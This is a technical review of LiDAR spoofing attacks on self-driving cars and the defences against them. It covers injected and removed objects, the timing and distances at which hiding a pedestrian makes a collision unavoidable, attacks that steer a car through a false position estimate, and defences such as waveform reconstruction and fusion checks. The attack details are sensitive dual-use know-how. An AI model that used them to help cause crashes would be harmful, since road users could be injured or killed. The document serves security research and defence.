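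Delayed LiDAR data can still show smooth, realistic motion. If an oncoming vehicle is closing at 20 m/s, a one-second delay makes it appear 20 m farther away than it is, but its speed looks normal. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed LiDAR data in a simulation of the Autoware driving stack. In one run, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck in time, and in another it reacted to a vehicle that had already passed. In the survey's own test, a one-second LiDAR delay made BEVFusion miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. The gate may reject the first delayed detections because they no longer match the predictions. Once the tracker has started new tracks from the old data, however, it is unlikely to reject them, because their motion looks realistic.

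## When does a false detection make the car brake, speed up or crash?

A false track may still have no effect on how the car drives. A phantom car beyond the kerb gives the planner no reason to brake, and hiding a pedestrian matters only if the car would otherwise have slowed down for them. In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues developed a method for finding which attacks can affect braking or steering.

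### What an attack needs in order to cause harm

The method represents each attack as a graph, which the survey calls a System Error Propagation Graph. The graph starts with the physical attack, continues through errors in the car's software, and ends with a consequence on the road, such as a collision. An error follows a link only if it meets that link's condition. Each error also has ratings, including how continuous it is from frame to frame, how precisely the attacker controls it, and how far from the car it appears.

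An error caused by LiDAR spoofing first has to remain after fusion, which in the graph happens only if the LiDAR dominates the fused result. It then has to last long enough to pass tracking. Finally, it has to be close to the moving victim vehicle, or the prediction module has to predict that it will come close.

In the survey's graphs, an injected false car can cause braking even if it drops out of some frames. But a removal attack has to hide a real object in practically every frame to cause a collision, because trackers keep following real objects through short gaps in detection.

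On closeness, the survey considers it difficult to spoof an object within 5 m of a modern sensor, which is why it favours a moving false car at medium distance. But a car at speed brakes for things much farther away than 5 m. To stop from speed *v* within a distance *d*, it has to decelerate at

a = v² / 2d

A car travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) must brake firmly, at 3.5 m/s², to stop before a stationary object 40 m ahead. If the object is 20 m ahead, the car must brake at about 7 m/s², which is close to the limit for an ordinary car on a dry road. The object would have to be within 5 m to force braking that hard only if the car were travelling below about 30 km/h. At normal road speeds, a stationary false car can therefore be far enough away to avoid the close-range problem and still cause an emergency stop.

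An unnecessary stop is dangerous mainly for the vehicle behind. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the rear vehicle hits the one in front when its driver's reaction time is longer than the time gap between them. For example, a driver who follows one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the vehicle in front.

The graph gives no probabilities, so the strength of each link has to come from experiments.

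### Emergency stops and collisions in simulation

In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues tested the frustum attack on Baidu Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. The victim vehicle was following a target car, with the attacker on the far side of that car. Partway through the drive, false points appeared in front of the target. Apollo detected them as a new, nearby object, and the victim vehicle made an emergency stop in the middle of its lane.

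The researchers had no clear way to change the simulator's sensor data while it was running, so they recorded a normal drive, added the false points to the recording and ran Apollo on the result offline. They then replayed Apollo's commands in the simulator. The commands matched those of the normal drive until the emergency braking began, which is good evidence that the false points triggered it. The evidence about what happened next is weaker, because Apollo never received the sensor data the car would have collected once it braked. With that updated data, Apollo might have released the brakes again.

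The researchers had also planned to put false points behind the target, where detectors had proved more vulnerable. They dropped the plan because Apollo could barely take evasive action, even when they sent a simulated car straight at it and supplied perfect data about that car. They therefore never tested how Apollo would drive in response to the false car from their tracking experiment, which seemed to accelerate towards the victim.

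The later malware study did run closed-loop tests, in which the car responded to the altered data as it drove. Using another simulator, CARLA, Hallyburton and colleagues intercepted the LiDAR data and altered it before it reached Apollo 7.0, a version that used camera-LiDAR fusion. In one test, a false object in a clear lane caused an emergency stop, although the attack left the camera images unchanged. The 2022 study did not report a test of naive spoofing against Apollo's fusion, and this is the closest available result.

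In the other test, the malware replayed LiDAR data in reverse as the victim car approached a stationary car, and the victim crashed into it. Reversed data can make a stationary car seem to drive away. If the victim approaches at 10 m/s, the gap in the reversed data grows at 10 m/s, so the stationary car appears to be travelling at 20 m/s. The study shows one example of each outcome and gives no success rates. Malware can also replace points more freely than a laser can.

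Yoshida and colleagues simulated a removal attack on Autoware Universe. They based the share of points removed in each frame on measurements from physical attacks on moving vehicles, so the simulated attack was about as reliable as a real one. The car hit a parked vehicle in all five runs with LiDAR alone and in all five runs with each of two camera-LiDAR configurations.

The camera made no difference because Autoware Universe used it only to label clusters of LiDAR points, and the attack erased those points. This explanation is more persuasive than the collision counts, since five runs is a small sample. Even if the true collision rate were only 55%, all five runs would end in a collision about one time in 20. The researchers also don't report a collision rate without the attack.

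### Can an attack make the car speed up?

In the motorway example from the 2022 tracking experiment, the vehicle ahead seemed to pull away. Hallyburton and colleagues expected adaptive cruise control to speed up the car, but they did not connect the false track to a cruise controller, so the acceleration is an inference.

A rough calculation suggests that such a short attack would do little harm by itself. If the victim vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s² while the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the gap shrinks by 0.5 m in the first second and 12.5 m in five seconds. At 25 m/s, a car following 1.5 seconds behind has a gap of 37.5 m, so it would still have room to slow down after the attack ended. The greater danger is that the car ahead brakes during the attack, while the victim's software is wrongly tracking it as pulling away.

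### A roadside attack on a car at 60 km/h

Simulations leave out the physical problem of keeping a laser on a small, moving sensor. At 100 m, an aiming error of one degree moves the beam 1.7 m off target. Earlier laser attacks on moving targets were limited to about 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reported attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The roadside system tracked the car's LiDAR automatically and started the attack from about 110 m away.

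The researchers ran the tests on a private road with a human driver. They used high-frequency removal to try to hide a pedestrian beside the lane from a LiDAR on the car's roof. They made four runs at each of six speeds and began measuring when the car was 70 m from the pedestrian. They tested two sensors, the Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation, and the Hesai AT128. Because the AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, they used the adaptive version of the attack on it.

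The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h. For runs under attack, it lists the paper's attack success rate, taken here as the share of frames with a miss. The figures without an attack are calculated from the detection rates in normal runs.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
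| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian in at least 96% of frames at all six speeds until the car was 20 m away. The sample is small, however. At 60 km/h, the car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds, so four runs at ten frames per second provide only about 24 frames for each row. In a row that size, 96% means the detector found the pedestrian in roughly one frame.

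The 20 m mark matters because it is about the shortest distance in which a car can stop from 60 km/h. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs

d = v² / 2a = 16.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 20 m

Sato and colleagues note that this excludes the distance covered before braking starts. If the software needs half a second to confirm the pedestrian and apply the brakes, the car travels another 8 m, so it must detect them from about 28 m away. If it first detects them at 20 m, it will hit them at nearly 40 km/h. The attack's lower success rate in the last 20 m therefore does little to prevent a collision, because by then the car can no longer avoid a pedestrian in its path.

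### How well did fingerprinting hold up?

The results for the AT128 are harder to interpret because the detector, Apollo's version of PointPillars, often missed the pedestrian at shorter distances even without the attack. Beyond 50 m, it detected the pedestrian in every frame without the attack and in none with it. At 20 to 30 m, the distance that matters most for braking, it missed the pedestrian about half the time in both cases, so the attack had no measurable effect. In the last 10 m, it missed the pedestrian less often under attack than without it, which suggests that these figures are unreliable.

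Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at shorter distances mainly to their equipment. The adaptive attack has to pick up the LiDAR's light in each sweep, and it sometimes failed to. They expect better equipment to solve this but have not demonstrated it.

Stationary tests provide better evidence that the adaptive attack can defeat fingerprinting. Indoors, across a 20° arc, it removed all of the points from the AT128 and 96% of those from the XT32, the fingerprinted sensor that had resisted the group's earlier attack. The ordinary high-frequency attack removed at most about 20%. Outdoors, the adaptive attack kept PointPillars from detecting a real car 12 m from the XT32, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

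Fingerprinting still limited how much of the scene the attacker could erase. When the researchers widened the arc to 60°, the attack removed only 38% of the XT32's points, compared with 90% of the AT128's. A narrow arc is enough to hide a pedestrian or a distant car, but a very close vehicle or several road users spread across the view would be harder to hide.

### A false wall at speed

The researchers also injected a false wall in front of the moving car. They used the VLP-32c, a first-generation sensor, because this attack depends on a predictable scan pattern. When the car was travelling at 60 km/h and was 20 to 30 m from the wall, the wall contained about 1,000 points and covered roughly 10° of the sensor's view. At 25 m, the wall would be 4.6 m wide, which is wider than a typical traffic lane.

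The wall shrank as the car approached. In the last 10 m, it had about 400 points and covered less than 5°, which is 40 cm at 5 m. By then, a car that had reacted to the wall would already be braking. Sato and colleagues conclude that hard braking would be inevitable, but in this test they counted points and did not check whether a detector reported an object.

### Attacks on a vehicle that drove itself

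To test the effect on driving, the researchers attacked a small vehicle that ran Autoware.ai, an older version of Autoware. The vehicle carried a VLP-32c LiDAR sensor and detected objects by grouping LiDAR points that were close together, without a neural network. The paper doesn't describe using a camera for detection.

In the removal test, the researchers put an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of it. With the attack, the software switched from following an object to driving forward, and the vehicle ran into the mock car. The researchers kept its speed to 5 km/h or less to avoid damage. In the injection test, the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, the fastest they could test on that road. It stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

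The low speed in the removal test made the vehicle easier to aim at, but it also meant the attack had to keep the mock car hidden almost until contact. At 5 km/h, the vehicle could stop within about 15 cm, and it took around five seconds to cover the last 7 m, or about 50 LiDAR sweeps at ten per second. On a fast car, the attack would have to work only until the car was too close to stop.

These were the first published tests in which LiDAR spoofing changed the behaviour of a real vehicle controlled by driving software. They demonstrated the effect but reported no success rates, and they used an old sensor with neither timing randomisation nor fingerprinting. A person drove the car at 60 km/h, so no experiment has yet combined a real laser attack, normal road speed and software control. The researchers think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. This is a reasonable inference for a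 car that relies on LiDAR alone, because the attack worked about as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h.

It is less certain that a false detection would change how a car with cameras drives. Sato and colleagues cite the Autoware.ai results as evidence that highly automated cars depend heavily on LiDAR, and they consider sensor fusion far from sufficient as a defence. But the Autoware.ai tests didn't use a camera, so they can't show how much one would have helped. The simulated collisions in Autoware Universe are better evidence, at least for a design that uses the camera only to label LiDAR detections.

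A robotaxi would present further obstacles. The attack system assumes a flat, straight road and tracks only one LiDAR at a time, while Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi system has four. The researchers say an attacker could use several attack systems at once. They also suggest that one might be enough, because only one LiDAR probably covers each part of the scene, to avoid interference.

### Steering by a false position

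LiDAR spoofing can also change how the car drives without faking or hiding a road user. Many self-driving cars estimate their position by scan matching, which compares the latest point cloud with a map or earlier sweeps. If spoofing makes this estimate wrong, the car steers to correct an error that does not exist. For example, software that places the car half a metre too far to the right will steer it half a metre to the left.

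Scan matching looks for the shift and rotation that bring the points closest to their counterparts. How firmly the points fix the position depends on the matrix

H = Σ JᵢᵀJᵢ

Here Jᵢ describes how much the mismatch at point *i* changes when the car's estimated position or direction changes slightly. If the smallest eigenvalue of H is close to zero, the estimate can shift in some direction with almost no effect on the match. This can happen beside a long, plain wall. The wall fixes the car's sideways position, but only features such as corners or poles fix its position along the wall. If an attacker removes those few features, the estimate can shift along the wall.

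Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, used this principle to find places where localisation was vulnerable. They attacked a ground vehicle outdoors and measured the effect on three localisation programs. Removal attacks caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 m, and injection attacks caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 m. A car touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 m on a local road, or 0.74 m on a motorway.

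In simulation, a removal attack from a carefully chosen place caused an average error of 14.1 m, compared with 1.1 m from random places. The physical test favoured the attacker because the vehicle relied on LiDAR alone for its position and the researchers limited the sensor's range to 50 m, which left fewer distant features to match.

Spoofing was much less effective in places with many buildings or other features until *D-SLAMSpoof* introduced a stronger attack in 2026. The attack injects a flat or corner-shaped false wall that moves slightly with each sweep. Each movement is small enough for the software to accept the false matches, so the error builds up. In simulations on a university campus, the moving wall caused an error of at least 3 m in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall.

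The attack also worked on two programs that combine LiDAR with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. In an indoor physical test, its success rate was close to 100% for all three programs tested. However, those figures come from processing each recorded dataset 100 times with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks. The test also used an old sensor, the VLP-16.

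Both studies measured errors in the estimated position, not how far a self-driving car would leave its lane as a result. A car might detect the error if it also uses satellite positioning or tracks lane markings with a camera. An undetected error can affect more than steering, because the software uses the car's position to place other road users on the map. When Zhang and colleagues shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre in a nuScenes scene, the prediction software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

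### Has anyone attacked a car on a public road?

None of the studies described so far reports a malicious LiDAR spoofing attack on a public road. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the researchers tested what attacks can do and did not search accident records. A brief injection attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, since an unnecessary stop looks much like one caused by an ordinary false detection. But high-frequency removal leaves a distinctive random pattern in the point cloud, which an investigator might find if the car had saved its LiDAR data.

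Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their system on public roads, although they describe it as costly. They suggest that someone might do so to damage a self-driving service's reputation. Before publishing, they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight self-driving companies. One car manufacturer asked them to delay publication so that it could investigate the impact.

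## What defences work, and at what cost?

The object detectors that cope best with missing points tend to be the easiest to fool with false ones, so a better detector may not defend against both removal and injection attacks. In the ATLAS benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ranked nine models by how well they resisted each attack, and the two rankings were nearly opposite (R² = 0.87).

Most defences give the car something else to check, such as the LiDAR's raw signal, earlier frames, a second estimate of distance or another vehicle's scan.

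### Recovering real echoes from a jammed scan

Stronger pulse fingerprints reduce a LiDAR's range, because eye-safety rules cap the total laser power. Giving pulses random shapes requires extra optical components and may make the sensor less sensitive, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*.

Neither method repairs a scan that an attacker has already jammed. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, showed that repair is possible with data that LiDARs normally discard. For each direction, the sensor records the full waveform, which is how the light varies over the whole receive window. The sensor's processor converts the strongest peak to a distance and discards the rest. During high-frequency jamming, the strongest peak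 usually comes from the attacker, but the waveform still contains the real echo as a weaker peak.

To find it, the researchers used the fact that many newer LiDARs fire several lasers at once and listen with a separate receiver for each. The attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all of these receivers record the same attack pulses at the same moments. The real echoes come from different surfaces and mostly arrive at different times. A neural network called PULSAR-Net labels each moment in each waveform as background, real echo or attack pulse, then blanks out the attack pulses:

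Â = A ⊙ (1 − M)

Here A is the set of recorded waveforms, M is 1 wherever the network detects an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The strongest peak left in each waveform gives the distance.

The researchers trained the network on simulated waveforms made from KITTI and nuScenes point clouds, and tested it on 100 simulated scenes from each dataset. They jammed the 90° in front of the car. For comparison, they averaged the simultaneous waveforms and subtracted the average from each. The table gives mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, with 25 lasers firing at once.

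| Condition | nuScenes, PointPillars | KITTI, PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 69.9 | 74.8 |
| Jammed, no defence | 0 | 0 |
| Jammed, average subtracted | 1.9 | 41.1 |
| Jammed, PULSAR-Net | 64.0 | 56.1 |

Subtraction weakened the real echoes and left behind some attack pulses, which became false points. PULSAR-Net also needs simultaneous lasers. With only one laser firing at a time, it still put 68% of the nuScenes points within 0.5 m of their true distance, but the remaining wrong points kept PointPillars' detection score below 1.

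In a physical test, the researchers used a laser to jam a production-ready LiDAR that they had developed with a manufacturer. They labelled 3,106 vehicles in 700 frames by hand. With the sensor stationary, the detector CenterPoint found 92% of the vehicles erased by the attack after reconstruction. In driving scenes with speeds of up to 30.5 km/h, it found 73%. The driving scenes had no attack-free recordings for comparison, so it is unclear how many of the other 27% CenterPoint would have missed without the attack. The researchers also did not analyse how often reconstruction created false objects in the driving scenes.

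The main drawback is the amount of data. In the simulated sensor, each direction has 800 intensity values instead of a single distance, or about 46 million values per sweep. PULSAR-Net processed 31.7 sweeps per second on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card, fast enough for a LiDAR that completes 10 or 20 per second. But carmakers can use the method only if LiDAR manufacturers give them access to the waveforms. The method would also do little for older sensors such as the VLP-16, which fires one laser at a time.

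To get past the defence, an attacker would have to send different pulses to individual receivers inside a moving LiDAR, which the researchers consider impractical. They tested the method only against jamming, so its effect on carefully timed false points is unknown.

To save computing power, Yoshida and colleagues suggest running PULSAR-Net only after a separate program has detected jamming. They point to a detector described in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a study from Keio University and the University of California, Irvine. They report that it has a success rate of at least 90% at cruising speed. Several researchers worked on both studies. For everyday use, the false alarm rate matters just as much. At ten sweeps per second, one false alarm in 10,000 sweeps would mean one about every 17 minutes.

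### Does a new object have a plausible past?

A real car 8 m ahead was normally nearby a moment earlier, but a spoofed one may appear suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, a defence that uses this difference.

3D-TC2 uses a network called MotionNet to predict the current scene from the previous 20 point clouds. The prediction is a map seen from above, with each small cell labelled as vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle, other or background. The normal detector draws boxes around objects in the current point cloud, and 3D-TC2 flattens each box onto the map and finds the most common label inside it. If the detector reports a car where most cells are labelled background, 3D-TC2 flags the car as a possible attack.

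The researchers added one false object about 8 m ahead in each of 362 nuScenes frames. The table shows how many false objects 3D-TC2 caught, out of those that fooled the detector.

| False object | Caught with PointPillars | Caught with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

The 95% for cyclists may be misleading. In normal scenes, at most 10% of the cells inside cyclist boxes had the bicycle label, so the check could easily flag real cyclists too. MotionNet classifies only about 19% of cyclists correctly, compared with 77% of pedestrians. For cars, the match in normal scenes was above 80%, so the 98% is more credible. The paper gives no separate false alarm rate.

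3D-TC2 runs at 41 frames per second with PointPillars and adds about 5 milliseconds to each frame. These figures assume the car has enough computing power to run a second neural network, MotionNet, in parallel with the detector. The researchers calculated them using the networks' running times from earlier papers. With SECOND, which takes 50 milliseconds per frame, the same calculation gives about 18 frames per second.

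The larger limitation is that each false object lasted for only one frame. Once an attacker has kept a false car in view for two seconds, the earlier point clouds contain it too, and MotionNet may predict it like any real car. *ADoPT*, a later check that follows clusters of points, also relies on consistency over time. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) says that 3D-TC2 may struggle with stationary or barely moving objects. You and colleagues expect 3D-TC2 to notice a real object that suddenly vanishes, but not one that the LiDAR has never detected.

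A strict check on an object's history could also be dangerous when there is no attack. A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history in the point cloud, and a car that waits for that history to build up loses braking time.

### Wet roads

Rain weakens several of these checks. Capraru, Lupu and colleagues explain in *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* that a film of water on the road acts like a mirror and reflects the laser light away from the sensor. In heavy rain, the number of ground points beyond 12 m fell by more than 90%.

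CARLO and Shadow-Catcher recognise a false car by the LiDAR points behind it. On a wet road, that area may be empty, as it would be behind a real car. In earlier wet-road experiments, both kinds of check failed from about 10 m onwards.

Rain causes a different problem for checks over time, because it makes the point count of real objects fluctuate. A car 13 m away returned about 100 points in rain of 10 mm per hour and 50 in rain of 40 mm per hour. Software that tolerates such changes may also accept false objects, while software that doesn't will raise false alarms about real ones. Capraru and colleagues infer this trade-off from the point counts and do not report rain tests of 3D-TC2 or ADoPT. Rain also hinders attackers by shortening their range.

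### A separate score for each sensor

To stop one sensor from outweighing the other in a track's score, Hallyburton and colleagues kept a score for each sensor alongside the combined one in their malware study. A track has to pass two tests:

L(combined) ≥ τ(c) and |L(LiDAR) − L(camera)| < τ(v)

The first test is the usual one, which requires enough total evidence. The second rejects the track if the sensors' scores differ too much.

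In the earlier example of a false car that only the LiDAR detects, each LiDAR detection adds 3 and each camera miss subtracts 2.3, so the first test eventually accepts the car. But the gap between the two scores grows by 5.3 per frame, so the second test soon rejects it. Because the second test responds to persistent disagreement, one missed detection hardly affects it, which makes it more tolerant of misses than LIFE's object matching.

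The calculation needs almost no computing power and no new sensors. It works less well against the frustum attack, because the camera keeps detecting the real car in the same direction. Both scores therefore rise together, and the gap between them stays small. In the KITTI tests, the monitor reduced the extra false tracks from this attack only from 0.84 to 0.39 per frame.

### Giving the camera its own estimate of distance

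The study's second defence estimates a 3D position from the image before comparing the sensors' data, which removes the ambiguity that the frustum attack exploits.

A network called PGD estimates each object's distance from a single camera image, using the object's apparent size and the surrounding scene. One tracker then follows the camera's 3D detections and another follows the LiDAR's. The software matches the two sets of tracks and combines each matching pair with covariance intersection, a method for merging two estimates when the correlation between their errors is unknown. The researchers call this design track-to-track fusion.

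Take the frustum attack in which a real car is 25 m away and the LiDAR reports it at 32 m. Suppose the camera's distance estimate is typically off by 7%, or 1.75 m at this range, and the LiDAR's by 0.3 m. The squared difference between the tracks, divided by the combined squared uncertainty, is

g = 7² / (1.75² + 0.3²) ≈ 15.5

This is far above 6.63, the 99% threshold of a typical gate, so the tracks do not match. An ordinary camera box would have matched because it contains no distance information.

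The protection weakens with range. At 60 m, a 7% error is 4.2 m, so the same 7 m shift gives g ≈ 2.8 and passes. The attacks in the study targeted only vehicles within 40 m, so the results do not show how well the defence works farther away.

Two cameras can estimate distance more accurately by triangulation. If *f* is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and δ is the matching error in pixels, the distance error is roughly

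error ≈ Z²δ / (fB)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, cameras 0.5 m apart and a matching error of half a pixel, the depth error is 0.6 m at 25 m and 3.6 m at 60 m. Placing the cameras 1 m apart halves both depth errors, which would be enough to expose the 7 m shift at 60 m. This defence requires a second camera and careful calibration, and darkness or glare can affect both cameras at once.

The next table compares the two defences with ordinary fusion. It shows the share of scenes in which an attack changed the number of objects that a safety rule classed as dangerous, first for KITTI and then for nuScenes. In the two replay attacks, the malware replaces current LiDAR data with a recent recording, played forwards or in reverse.

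| Attack | Ordinary fusion | Separate scores | Track-to-track fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False object | 56%, 36% | 25%, 22% | 3%, 2% |
| Forward replay | 44%, 31% | 28%, 17% | 8%, 2% |
| Reverse replay | 44%, 23% | 17%, 14% | 14%, 2% |
| Frustum attack | 60%, 57% | 35%, 41% | 0%, 1% |

These results are good, but weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction puts the success rate of false-object attacks below 20% with separate scores, and the rate of safety-critical incidents below 5% for every attack with track-to-track fusion. Four figures in the table exceed those limits. The paper also says that both defences cut false tracks fivefold under reverse replay. On KITTI they did better, reducing the extra false tracks from 2.22 per frame to 0.35 with separate scores and to none with track-to-track fusion.

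### Why do both defences lose real objects?

When the sensors disagree about an object, neither defence can identify which sensor is wrong, so both drop the object. In the KITTI frustum tests, the attack made ordinary fusion miss 0.28 more real objects per frame. The increase was 0.53 with separate scores and 0.41 with track-to-track fusion. The safety figures in the table above do not include these additional missed objects.

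Track-to-track fusion also missed more real objects than the other designs when nobody was attacking. A car using it for protection would have this weakness on every journey, even if it was never attacked. Hallyburton and colleagues expect better camera-based distance estimates to reduce the problem. They also suggest comparing a suspicious object with the data around it, since moving a car's LiDAR points should leave traces nearby, but they did not test this.

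### Comparing scans between vehicles

Another vehicle can help identify which sensor is wrong, because it views the scene from a different place and the attacker's laser is probably not aimed at it. In a 2023 study, Zhang and colleagues had nearby vehicles exchange point clouds.

Each vehicle marks an occupied area for every object, covering the object and the ground hidden behind it. If vehicle A detects an obstacle at least partly outside the areas vehicle B has marked as occupied, the system classes the obstacle as false. Points that belong to no detected object may be left over from a removal attack, so the system also compares those with B's scan. It then treats ground as unsafe only if both vehicles have marked it as occupied.

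A second view can also expose a frustum attack. False points 7 m behind a car line up with it from the victim's position, but from the side they lie on open road. The study did not test that attack.

The driving controller keeps the car out of the unsafe area with a rule called a control barrier function. If h is the car's margin from the edge of the area, each planned step must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

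where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2 and a margin of 10 m, the car may use up at most 2 m of the margin in the next step. The permitted approach shrinks as the car gets closer, so it never reaches the edge.

The researchers tested the detection method in the CARLA simulator with two vehicles 20 m apart and a pedestrian between them. The system correctly classified one false obstacle, two removal attacks and one scene without an attack. In a separate run, the controller steered a simulated car around an unsafe area. These demonstrations don't provide a success rate.

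The shared unsafe area is mathematically guaranteed to contain every real obstacle within both vehicles' view. The guarantee assumes that at most one attack is taking place, that a spoofer can affect only one LiDAR, and that the neighbour has not falsified its scan. Trusting the neighbour creates a new risk, because the area includes only ground that both vehicles consider occupied. A malicious neighbour could remove a pedestrian from the area by sending a scan that omits them. If the system instead avoided everything that either vehicle reported, the neighbour could stop the car by inventing an obstacle. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* studied attackers of this kind, who need no laser.

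Digital signatures could prove which vehicle sent a scan, but not that the scan is accurate. With more neighbours, the vehicles could vote on whether an object is real, but a quiet road may have no other vehicles nearby. The vehicles also need fast communication and accurate positions. If one car's estimate of its direction is off by half a degree, an object 50 m away will appear about 0.4 m out of place on the shared map.

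### What should the car do when it is unsure?

Detection alone does not make the car safe. Yoshida and colleagues recommend that a car under attack slow down or drive to a secure place, using reconstructed LiDAR data if it has any. Slowing down helps because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 m to stop from 60 km/h needs only 5 m from 30 km/h.

Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car slows from 60 to 30 km/h in about four seconds and 52 m. If the sensors start to disagree about an object 70 m ahead, the car can slow down gently, collect more evidence and still have room to stop. If they start to disagree at 25 m, it must either brake hard immediately or risk a collision.

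As a compromise between keeping and dropping a disputed object, the planner could let it limit the car's speed but require stronger evidence before an emergency stop. A real pedestrian whom only the camera detects would then still slow the car, and a false car that only the LiDAR detects would be less likely to cause a rear-end collision. The published tests of the defences above do not include such a policy.

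Caution also gives attackers an easier goal. Someone who wants to disrupt a robotaxi service may be satisfied if cars crawl or pull over whenever they pass a certain spot. Stopping in a live lane or a tunnel can also be hazardous, so the safest response depends on the road. Even so, a slow car is usually much less dangerous than a fast one with a blinded LiDAR.

### Do vehicle regulations cover sensor spoofing?

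UN Regulation No. 155, a cybersecurity regulation that the European Union has applied to all new cars since July 2024, covers sensor spoofing only in general terms. The regulation's annex of threats includes manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, but its example is using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. Manufacturers must also assess other relevant risks and take proportionate measures against them, so they can't ignore laser attacks just because the example is different. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, so the regulation does not bind robotaxi fleets there.

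ISO/SAE 21434, the industry's main standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, describes how to identify, rate and treat risks during a vehicle's development and use. It does not prescribe particular technologies or set a spoofing test that a LiDAR or fusion system has to pass. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard and still conclude that LiDAR spoofing is too unlikely to justify the cost of a specific defence.
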